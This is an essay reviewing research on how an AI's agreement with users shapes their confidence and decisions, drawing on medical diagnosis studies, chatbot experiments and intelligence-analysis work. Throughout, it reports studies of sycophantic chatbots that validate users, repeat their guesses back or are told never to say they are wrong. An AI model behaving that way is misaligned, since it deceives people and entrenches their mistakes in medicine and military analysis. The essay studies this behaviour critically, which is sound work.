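Agreement from an AI that doesn't know the user's opinion can be good evidence that the user is right. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums as normal or as showing one of two conditions. Immediately afterwards, participants saw the same photographs with suggestions supposedly from an AI, which one of the researchers had invented and made correct for 18 of the 21. Participants' first judgments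 were right 64% of the time overall, but the published counts imply that they were right at least 87% of the time when the suggestion matched them.

Participants were therefore usually justified in becoming more confident when this AI agreed with them. If the AI had just repeated their first judgments, those judgments would still have been right only 64% of the time. Professionals who learn from an ordinary diagnostic tool that agreement is informative might treat a sycophantic chatbot's agreement the same way, but none of these experiments tested this.

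### Willingness to accept matching advice

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave case descriptions to mental health professionals and to psychology students who understood assessment and triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). Participants made an initial diagnosis and received an assessment and triage recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted and accepted the recommendation more readily when it matched their diagnosis. Those who reported greater expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment.

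The result for acceptance is weak evidence of bias, because someone who ignores the AI entirely will still "accept" every recommendation that matches their own view. Lower trust in an AI that disagrees can also be reasonable. Suppose a psychologist chooses between two options and is right 80% of the time. She thinks the AI is equally likely to be good (also right 80% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good AI would disagree with her in 32% of cases and a useless one in 50%, so after one disagreement she should lower her estimate that it is good from 50% to 39%. If she were right 95% of the time, she should lower it to about 32%. (All these figures are invented.)

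Experts have good reason to be more sceptical if they are more accurate, but Bashkirova and Krpan's finding is about self-reported expertise. Trust and acceptance also don't show whether the AI made the diagnoses better or worse.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task with a measurable answer. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate.

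The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Rosbach and colleagues examined how pathologists revised their estimates after AI advice, in cases where the first and final estimates were both more than five points off. They compared advice that was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction with advice that was further away. They measured reliance as the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the pathologist closed, so moving from 40% to 50% after AI advice of 60% gives a reliance of 0.5. Reliance averaged 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Confidence averaged 3.87 with close advice and 3.24 with distant advice. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 when it was close and 0.43 when it was distant.

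Rosbach and colleagues conclude that agreement triggered confirmation bias, but their evidence is weak. The standard errors of the two weights are 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The reliance measure is also misleading when the AI's advice is close to the pathologist's first estimate. If a pathologist and the AI both say 40% and the pathologist says 46% two weeks later, the formula gives 0.5, even though the pathologist did not move towards the AI's estimate. And because the researchers selected cases that ended in error, the comparison cannot show whether the AI made pathologists more or less accurate.

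The gap in confidence is larger, but Rosbach and colleagues report it without a significance test. Differences in image clarity may also explain it, since a clear image makes it easier both to agree with the AI and to feel sure. Clinicians' own accounts in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* do support an effect on confidence. Some said that AI information that matched their treatment plan had made them more confident. One, who had decided against giving a patient fluids, felt reassured on learning that most clinicians had done the same. But many others who agreed with the AI said it had not influenced their decision.

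### When the person and the AI are both wrong

The AI in Hedman and colleagues' study gave the wrong diagnosis for three photographs. Participants' first judgments of these photographs were wrong in 455 cases, and in 411 of those (90%) they were still wrong after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their first judgments were correct in 322 cases, and in 174 of those (54%) they changed to a wrong answer after seeing the suggestion.

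No group looked at the photographs twice without an AI, so the 90% does not measure the effect of confirmation. Perhaps few people would have corrected themselves even without the AI's advice. Each photograph had two possible wrong answers, so some of the 455 errors may have differed from the AI's. Average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale for these three photographs and rose from 4.0 to 4.3 for the others. Confidence may still have risen among people whose errors the AI confirmed, because the average for the three photographs also includes people whom the AI contradicted.

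Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rikard Rosenbacke of physicians who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong judgment after the AI confirmed it, and these confirmed mistakes made up two thirds of all errors. Victor Rosenbacke (2026), in *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, found a similar pattern in 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. They seldom revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, whether or not the diagnosis was right, and often revised one when the AI disagreed. Victor Rosenbacke's study is a bachelor's thesis and needs confirmation, but the pattern is unsurprising, because doctors have good reason to move on when a usually accurate AI agrees with them, and they can't tell from its agreement when it is mistaken.

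Software can reinforce this habit. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 doctors diagnose ten written cases and showed them GPT-5.2's diagnosis after each one. If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor went straight to the next case. If they differed, the software asked whether the doctor wanted to revise. One group also saw a prompt about responsibility when the diagnoses differed, and 72% of its final diagnoses were right, compared with 59% in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference 4 to 21 points). Another group was told that doctors and AI developers shared responsibility equally, and 50% of its final diagnoses were right. That was not significantly lower than in the control group, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was significantly wider.

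Attention to disagreements seems to have helped, but it could not correct cases in which doctor and AI had made the same mistake, because the software had already moved on to the next case. The doctors rated their confidence again only after disagreements, so the experiment could not measure how much agreement had reassured them.

*AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) advises physicians to reach their own decision before consulting an AI. An experiment with trainee teachers in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* supports this advice. Deciding first makes people less likely to adopt the AI's error, but it does not expose an error they already share with the AI. With a sycophantic chatbot, it would help only if the person kept the decision private, since the chatbot might otherwise repeat it back.

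### Experience

Hedman and colleagues compared participants by years of clinical work. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses before and after participants saw the AI's suggestions.

| Correct diagnoses, in % | Medical students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (18 photographs), alone | 69 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| AI right, with AI | 83 | 81 | 83 | 87 |
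| AI wrong (3 photographs), alone | 35 | 40 | 42 | 56 |
| AI wrong, with AI | 17 | 24 | 27 | 36 |

The most experienced doctors were the most accurate throughout. Yet wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, slightly more than for any other group, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced participants more often. Their figures imply that wrong advice overturned about 47% of correct judgments among the most experienced doctors and 55% among the least experienced. These percentages are based on only about 57 and 94 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

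Senior specialists are sometimes less willing than junior doctors to accept advice that contradicts them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it contradicted their own, while doctors in training accepted it in about 82%. The professors were not especially good at choosing when to resist. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was wrong in 15 of 26 cases, whereas 96% of the AI diagnoses that clinicians accepted were correct. Experts who hold to their own diagnosis against an AI this accurate will usually be wrong.

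Other research on the effect of expertise is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found 11 studies of whether expertise affects how clinicians act on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often than novices in four, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject wrong advice, though those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it.

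Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a newer study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. A persuasive explanation made members of the public more likely to trust an AI's view of a skin condition, whether or not that view was right. The explanation had a much weaker effect on people with clinical training, but it still influenced them. However, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, have trouble learning from evidence that goes against an AI's suggestions.

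Professionals also don't always act on their scepticism. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment rather than the AI's advice.

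Little of this evidence isolates what experts do when an AI agrees with them. When an AI contradicts experts, they have a reason to look again and the knowledge to do it well, but its agreement gives them no such reason. In Victor Rosenbacke's thesis, the better dermatologists gained more when a correct AI contradicted them, but even the top quarter did not reliably catch errors that the AI shared. Experience should still reduce the harm from false agreement, because experts make fewer mistakes for an AI to confirm. But there is little sign that experience helps them notice the mistakes they do make once an AI has agreed.

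### Aircraft identification and knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's task is the closest of these to military work, although the participants were ordinary adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

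Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would have agreed with about half of the first answers, however skilled the participants were. If nobody abandoned an answer that the advice supported, participants changed about 46% of the answers it contradicted. Horowitz and Kahn do not separate the rounds where the advice agreed from those where it disagreed, so their results show how readily people followed advice, but not whether agreement made them more certain or less willing to reconsider.

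Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. Horowitz and Kahn also combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index of experience with AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI are averse to it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot use it in a more balanced way.

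A low rate of change can also mean that people ignored good advice, since half of the advice was correct. The share of changes that corrected an error is more useful. Among people who had done badly in practice, changes made on an algorithm's advice corrected an error about half the time when people had little background in AI, and nearly 70% of the time when they had a lot. Few participants were near the top of the index, though, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. The researchers also measured people's background instead of varying it, so education or general ability may explain part of the pattern.

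Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and have no obvious reason to do it differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has since compared the public with people from the United States Military Academy and reports less automation bias in the military group.

Familiarity with AI may have a different effect on confidence. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, physicians with more exposure to AI were more likely to say that an AI tool's result had made them more confident in their final decision, although they did not report more trust in the tool. This too is only an association, and the question did not separate results that agreed with the physician from results that didn't. People who know more about AI may be better at choosing when to follow it, but there is no good evidence here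 that they give less weight to its agreement with them.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, citing research by Ask and Granhag in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time. To test this, they gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images and blurred each of these images shortly before time ran out, though the pathologists could still answer late.

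Reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Average confidence barely changed (3.65 without and 3.63 with). For cases they selected, the researchers also estimated how much of the gap between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure remained at the end. About 65% remained without the countdown and 56% with it. They take the smaller share as a sign that time pressure weakened confirmation bias.

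But the smaller share could simply result from the greater reliance on the AI, because someone who moves further towards every AI estimate, near or far, leaves less of the gap between that estimate and their own. The difference between 65% and 56% is also small enough to be due to chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report no test of it. A countdown for each image may not resemble the time pressure of a day with too many cases.

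Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time, showed more heavily obscured aircraft, and always came last, so the effect of having less time is unclear on its own.

Time pressure thus seems to make people rely more on an AI, but neither study establishes that it changes how they respond when the AI agrees with them. If the same holds for chatbots, an analyst with ten minutes to report on the brigades would give the chatbot's answer more weight than she would with a whole day. If the chatbot had taken its answer from a guess in her question, she would be giving that extra weight to her own guess.

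## Why the experiments disagree, and whether people prefer agreement

The table covers the experiments that varied how much an AI agreed with its user. It leaves out the doctors and pathologists because the advice they received did not depend on what they thought.

| Experiment | Compared with | Outcome | Exposure | Right answer? | Effect of the more agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (quarrels) | Disapproving AI | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | One reply or an eight-turn chat | No, though a forum had judged the vignettes | More in the right, less willing |
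| Ibrahim and colleagues (personal conversations) | Challenging, neutral or no AI | Certainty | Three weeks | No | Surer than with the challenging AI, not significantly surer than with the neutral one |
| Rathje and colleagues (politics) | Chat about pets, challenging AI | Extremity, certainty | One short chat | No | Both rose with a validating AI; extremity did not rise significantly with a baseline model |
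| Naveed and Fain (policy proposals) | Baseline, accuracy-first AI | Opinion, confidence | Three short chats | No | No significant difference in average confidence |
| Batista and Griffiths (number puzzle) | Random examples | Finding the rule, confidence | Three rounds, about 5 minutes | Yes | Far fewer found the rule, and confidence stayed high |
| Bo and colleagues (debugging) | Less sycophantic AI | Quality of the repaired program | 10–15 minutes per program | Yes | Much less improvement |
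| Conlon and Schwardmann (economic decisions) | No chat | Choices, certainty | About 3 minutes per task | In 7 of 30 tasks | Baseline moderated choices, a more sycophantic model did not shift them, and both raised certainty |

Whether a task has a right answer doesn't explain why some experiments found harm and others didn't. Agreeable chatbots left people stuck on the puzzle and in debugging, but the baseline chatbot reduced errors on the economic tasks that had a correct answer. Length of exposure can't explain much either, because all but one of the experiments lasted minutes. The exception lasted three weeks and found no significant difference in certainty between affirmation and neutrality.

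### The comparison group

Conlon and Schwardmann's results depend heavily on the comparison group. The more sycophantic chatbot left choices 0.17 standard deviations more polarized than the baseline chatbot did, a clearly significant difference, but it had no significant effect compared with having no chat. If the researchers had run only the two chatbot groups, they could have reported that sycophancy polarizes people's choices.

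A sycophantic adviser can therefore be worse than a franker one but no worse than having no adviser. The experiments on quarrels and debugging do not contradict the economic results, because they compared an agreeable AI with one that condemned or corrected its users.

The choice of comparison group doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Rathje and colleagues also had a control group that received no advice on the topic. In both their experiment and the economic one, an AI instructed to be supportive made people surer of the side they had started on, and an ordinary model did not significantly push them further towards it. The results still conflict because the validating chatbot made political opinions slightly more extreme, while the more sycophantic economic adviser left choices about where they would have been without a chat.

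### The strength of the instruction

The instructions for the two economic chatbots differed by one sentence, whose addition roughly doubled the chatbot's bias towards considerations that supported the user's leaning, from 29 to 59 percentage points.

Across the tasks and both chatbots, each extra percentage point in the share of supporting considerations was associated with 0.011 standard deviations less depolarization. The extra sentence raised that share by about 15 points, which predicts about 0.17 standard deviations less depolarization and matches the difference the researchers found. The relationship was similar when they counted only the chatbot's reply to the ready-made opening message, before participants could influence the conversation with their own questions.

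Only 6 of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed correctly predicted both that the baseline chatbot would moderate choices and that sycophancy would push them the other way. Most of those who predicted moderation thought that more sycophancy would moderate choices further.

So the amount of sycophancy matters within an experiment, but it doesn't explain the differences between experiments well. Naveed and Fain told one of their personas never to say that the user was wrong, and it had no detectable effect on average confidence beyond that of the baseline. In the number puzzle, a chatbot with no instruction to agree did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. The validating political chatbot may have been more one-sided than the economic one, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments tested another's instructions on its own questions.

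### Beliefs and choices

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that most other studies measured beliefs or attitudes instead of choices. People might well become more confident without acting differently. Their own experiment measured both, so it can test this.

The extra sentence polarized choices and confidence by the same amount, about 0.17 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot, however, moderated choices but had no significant effect on the polarization of confidence. The two-option tasks explain part of this difference because they exaggerate the moderation of choices. The rest suggests that a person can make a more moderate choice and remain nearly as sure which side is right.

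But the division between beliefs and choices does not hold as a general rule. Participants in the same experiment also estimated what other people would choose. The baseline chatbot moderated these beliefs, bringing the two sides' estimates 0.11 standard deviations closer together. And the debugging students were acting on the sycophantic chatbot's advice when they made unhelpful changes to their programs.

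### How much useful information the AI added

The information the AI gave people explains the results across the whole table better than the other explanations do. The effect seems to depend on whether the AI tells people something both new to them and unwelcome. The baseline economic adviser raised some points against people's leanings, while the default chatbot in the number puzzle showed people little that would have exposed their mistake. In the political experiments, validation and challenge led to different attitudes only when the chatbots supplied facts.

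But patterns like this are easy to find after the results are in, and the experiments differ in many other ways. None of them varied the amount of opposing information while keeping the AI's agreement constant, so that amount is the most promising explanation for why the experiments disagree, but still a guess. The effect of the comparison group, by contrast, is visible within single experiments.

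Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two other reasons why a sycophantic adviser might still moderate choices. A little validation may make people more receptive to the points that follow it. They could not test this, because their experiment had no chatbot franker than the baseline. People may also discount an AI's agreement, as an employer discounts top grades when every applicant has them. The evidence for discounting is weak. Participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a major drawback of AI moderated their choices no more than the others did, and half of the debugging students noticed no difference between their two chatbots.

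### What people prefer

Much of the belief that people want agreement comes from a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that human raters favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how much each feature contributed to people's preferences. These features predicted the preferred response in new pairs 71.3% of the time, almost as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (about 72%).

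In practice, an agreeable response usually differs from its rival in other ways too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reexamined this kind of data and found that the two responses were often equally validating. When they weren't, whether raters preferred the more validating response, and by how much, depended on whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to correction, the subject, and how the raters had been asked to judge. The research so far therefore supports a modest preference for agreement that depends on the circumstances.

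Experiments in which people used the chatbots gave mixed results on whether people prefer agreement. In some, people rated affirming advice on their quarrels above disapproving advice, chose a validating political chatbot over a challenging one, and liked the accuracy-first persona least. In others, people rated the more sycophantic economic adviser slightly below the baseline, and the debugging students found their two chatbots about equally helpful and enjoyable.

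These results are consistent with each other if people dislike disagreement more than they want extra flattery. In the first group of studies, the less popular AI opposed or corrected its users. In the economic experiment, both chatbots sided with the user, one more strongly than the other.

Naveed and Fain provide the best test because they varied agreement in both directions from the baseline. The accuracy-first persona, which agreed less, scored well over half a point below the baseline for both respect and satisfaction. In the same estimates, the strongly sycophantic persona, which agreed more, scored 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and 0.12 points below it for satisfaction, and neither difference was significant.

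The baseline may have had little room to improve, since its satisfaction score averaged 4.41 out of 5. That can't be the whole explanation, because the economic chatbots averaged only about 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and extra sycophancy still lowered both ratings slightly.

A more serious problem for this reading is that the accuracy-first persona was also blunter than the others. The experiment by Yu and Rau, in which trust peaked somewhere between criticism and fawning, has the same problem. It is fairly well established that people like an AI less when it opposes them bluntly, but we don't yet know whether they would object to the same corrections from a tactful one.

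### Agreement with and without flattery

Most of these experiments changed what the AI said and how it said it at the same time. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied the two separately. In the study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Two versions shifted towards whatever opinion the user expressed, and two kept to a balanced view of benefits and risks. Within each pair, one version complimented the user and the other used a neutral tone.

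Shifting towards the user's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effects when it also gave compliments. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when several arrive together. Compliments also gave people more of a sense of talking to someone, which increased trust.

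The balanced chatbot did not argue against anyone, yet people trusted it less than the neutral-toned one that came to agree with them. This suggests that people partly like agreement itself, and don't merely dislike being opposed, at least when the agreement doesn't look like flattery. The experiment had only about 56 people per version, if the groups were equal, and covered one topic on which few people have much at stake. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, it also left people's attitudes to the cars largely unchanged, so greater trust came with little persuasion.

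Rehani and colleagues published a questionnaire in March 2026 that scores uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately, which allows a further check. The table shows how each score correlates with trust and with the intention to use the chatbot, in two samples of almost 300 readers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Rated behaviour of the chatbot | Trust | Intention to use |
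|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Uncritical agreement looks neutral here, but chatbots that agreed uncritically also tended to be obsequious (the correlations were 0.61 and 0.49). People's dislike of obsequiousness may therefore be hiding a liking for agreement. A rough correction using the published figures suggests that, among chatbots with the same obsequiousness score, the correlation between uncritical agreement and trust would be about 0.2 in both samples. This matches Sun and Wang's finding that people trust agreement more when it comes without fawning.

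These are only correlations, and the readers were judging conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Rehani and colleagues note that people who think they have made a good point may mistake sycophancy for an appropriate response. People could therefore dislike obsequiousness less when it is directed at them than these readers did.

If so, removing the gushing tone from a sycophantic model could make its agreement harder to recognise. An organisation that chose a chatbot by asking staff which one they trusted might then select the one whose sycophancy was hardest to notice.

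### Warmth and the decision to check

Trust ratings also miss influence that people don't notice. In *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne reported an experiment in which 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. About half the participants saw the answers in a plain style. The rest saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

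Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked or on how many questions they got right. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants visited an ordinary website for every question, and 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

When the chatbot was wrong, however, participants' odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm style. The published estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. The estimate was almost the same when the chatbot was right (1.9 times the odds, p = 0.057), although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant. Warmth may therefore make people go along with a chatbot more often, whether or not it is right.

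Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them saw it as a reason not to. The chatbot's answers did not depend on anyone's opinion, so it was friendly without being sycophantic. In the quarrel experiments, a friendly tone did not significantly change how much affirmation swayed people. The evidence that tone affects judgment is therefore thin, and certainly weaker than the evidence that content does.

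Access to a search engine also did not stop people from relying on the chatbot. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, while visits to ordinary websites made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues recommend using a second AI to check the first, but their data don't show that this would help, because participants chose their own sources and those who consulted a second AI may already have been better at such questions. A second chatbot could also repeat the user's opinion if the user reveals it.

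### Whether disagreement works

An AI that always disagrees does not solve the problem of misleading agreement, because its answer does not depend on the facts. Suppose the analyst with the two brigades on her screen uses a chatbot instructed to dispute whatever she proposes. It will answer "no" whether the brigades are on exercise or about to attack. The likelihood ratio of that answer is 1, as it is for a chatbot that always answers "yes", so she should stay at 70% rather than drop to 55% just because it objected.

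The experiments give this argument some support. In the number puzzle, constant contradiction lowered people's confidence but helped them find the rule much less than random sequences did. When the political chatbot challenged people without giving facts, their attitudes ended up no different from those of people whose chatbot had only validated them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a more demanding kind of disagreement in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, responded to that specific evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The shifts in the political experiments were far smaller.

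Later research on persuasion links an AI's influence to the number of checkable claims it makes, which is consistent with the idea that the evidence persuaded people. A chatbot that supplies tailored evidence gives people a reason to think they are wrong and addresses their existing reason for thinking otherwise, whereas a contrary chatbot only tells them they are wrong.

Tailoring makes disagreement more effective without making it more accurate. The model in the conspiracy experiment was instructed to reduce belief, so it selected evidence for one side, as a sycophantic chatbot does. This mostly brought people closer to the truth because the beliefs the researchers chose were mostly false. The same method could also talk someone out of a sound judgment.

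An adviser that doesn't know whether its user is right needs to supply evidence the user has missed, whether or not it supports the user's belief. The random sequences in the number puzzle came closest to this, and the group that received them gave by far the most correct answers. That group also had the highest dropout rate of the five, so an adviser may lose some users even when its evidence is impartial.

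## Intelligence analysts and commanders

Intelligence analysts tend to favour evidence that supports their own view, even without AI. Researchers measured this in Army analysts in the 1980s and, in 2004, in a group of professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence. Several writers on military affairs now argue that sycophantic AI will make the problem worse. They rely mostly on research with civilians, tests of AI models, and wartime events that have other plausible explanations.

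### How analysts became surer on balanced evidence

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy was most likely to attack. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, describe the procedure. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three attack routes and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 intelligence items and gave a new estimate after each. In each batch, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

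The evidence never favoured one of the two leading routes over the other, but the analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen at the start. They looked for evidence that confirmed their choice and gave it significantly more weight than evidence against it. They usually recognised when an item counted against their choice, but often then treated it as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception.

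Unequal weighting is enough to produce this rise. Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst watching the two brigades is 70% sure they are on exercise, and each new batch brings three reports that point to an exercise and three that point to an attack. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction, so the six cancel out and her confidence should stay at 70%. She reads every report and understands which way it points, but she gives the supporting reports their full 1.5 and the contrary ones only 1.2. Her confidence rises to 82% after one batch, 90% after two and 95% after three.

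Some rise in confidence would have been reasonable in the real experiment, because items that supported the two leading routes also counted against the third. A pair who began at 60% for their favourite, 30% for the runner-up and 10% for the third route could have ended at 67% for their favourite just by ruling out the third. The difference in weighting is therefore better evidence of bias than the rise in confidence.

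One could also defend the weighting because armies do plant false reports, and an analyst with good grounds for her view has some reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. Suppose she is 70% sure of an exercise rather than an attack, and each source is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). A report of an attack should lower her confidence that its source is good from 50% to 43%, and a report of an exercise should raise it to 55%.

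But the two reports together should still leave her at 70%. Her doubts about the contrary source come from her existing opinion, so if she uses them to discount the report, she counts that opinion twice. She could make the same mistake even with a chatbot that didn't flatter her. If she tells it what she thinks and asks how reliable each source is, it could correctly answer 43% and 55%, and she might mistake those numbers for an independent assessment.

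The analysts in Tolcott and colleagues' study rated the items only after the last batch. Some analysts may have been justifying a conclusion they had already reached, so the ratings may not show how they weighed each item when it arrived.

### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether the bias would appear in a different kind of problem. They recruited 24 employees of a research and development company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts for 1 to 18 years. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the experiment in a journal under the same title.

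Participants assessed three explanations for an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too fast or too far, friction might have caused a spark of static electricity, or the gun captain might have planted an incendiary device. After some background reading, participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the three explanations by how likely each seemed.

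The researchers arranged the evidence so that the explanations that looked strongest at first would look weaker later. They rated each item beforehand on a scale from −2 (strongly against an explanation) to +2 (strongly for it). The table shows the running total of their ratings after each batch.

| Explanation | After 15 items | After 30 | After 45 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming | 5.25 | 7.75 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
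| Static electricity | 2.25 | 5.00 | 7.25 | 9.00 |
| Planted device | 5.75 | 8.25 | 7.50 | 7.75 |

Someone who added up these ratings would have favoured the planted device at first and static electricity by the end. The totals are only a rough guide, because nobody told participants to combine the evidence this way.

Participants' current beliefs affected how much weight they gave a new item of evidence, but not which explanation they thought it supported. Lehner and colleagues call this a weighting bias, as opposed to an interpretation bias, and found it in people with and without intelligence experience. There is no agreed cause for the Navy explosion, so the experiment can't show that the bias led anyone to a wrong answer.

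Half of the participants used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which the analyst fills in a grid showing how far each item of evidence supports or contradicts each explanation. The method significantly reduced the bias only among people without intelligence experience. However, dividing 24 people by experience and method leaves about six in each group, which is too few to rule out a useful benefit for experienced analysts.

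The distinction between weighting and interpretation helps predict what a chatbot would do. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic experiment, an ordinary chatbot seems to have moderated people's choices by telling them things they had overlooked. In these two studies, the researchers had put the contrary evidence in front of the analysts, so the analysts had overlooked very little. A chatbot that only repeated that evidence would tell them nothing new.

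A sycophantic chatbot could still affect how much weight analysts give to evidence they already have. Suppose the analyst knows about the field hospital behind the two brigades but considers it a minor detail. The chatbot could reassure her that armies take medical units on large exercises too, which may well be true. A more useful chatbot might point out that this army has left them at home on its last five exercises, if it had that information. Neither study involved an AI, so neither tested replies like these.

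### Where military staff now use chatbots

Military organisations have started giving their staff chatbots, including for planning and intelligence work. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a new US defence platform that opened with a government version of Google's Gemini. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) says that in May 2026 the US government announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on classified networks. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that the US military used Anthropic's tools to plan its January raid into Venezuela. Planners were still using them in March, including in the Middle East, although the Pentagon had declared them a supply-chain risk and was working to replace them. The Dutch army is developing a chatbot called DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute's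 *Digital yes-men* announcement (2025). In China, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a security company's report. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes university-affiliated researchers building models that turn intercepts, satellite images and reports from human sources into finished assessments for commanders. These accounts show that the tools are available and what they are for, but not how often analysts tell a chatbot their own view before asking for its view.

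### A Chinese test with five officers

China's National University of Defense Technology has tested a language model as a "digital chief of staff", according to Агеев's Russian-language report *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*. The system filters battlefield information for what matters most to the mission's success. In simulated amphibious landings involving five officers with 12 years of service, it reportedly sped up decisions by 43% and remained more than 90% accurate when communications were jammed.

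The report is a weak source, and it is unclear what the officers did. It describes them as the AI's opponents but also says the AI helped human commanders decide faster. Even if the speed and accuracy figures are right, they don't measure what happens when a commander tells the system which plan he prefers. The system might be over 90% accurate when it works alone but much less accurate once a commander has stated his preference.

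*What is Human in Judgment?* found lower automation bias among people from the United States Military Academy. That doesn't settle the question either, because an officer who is good at resisting AI advice may not be as good at doubting his own beliefs when the advice confirms them.

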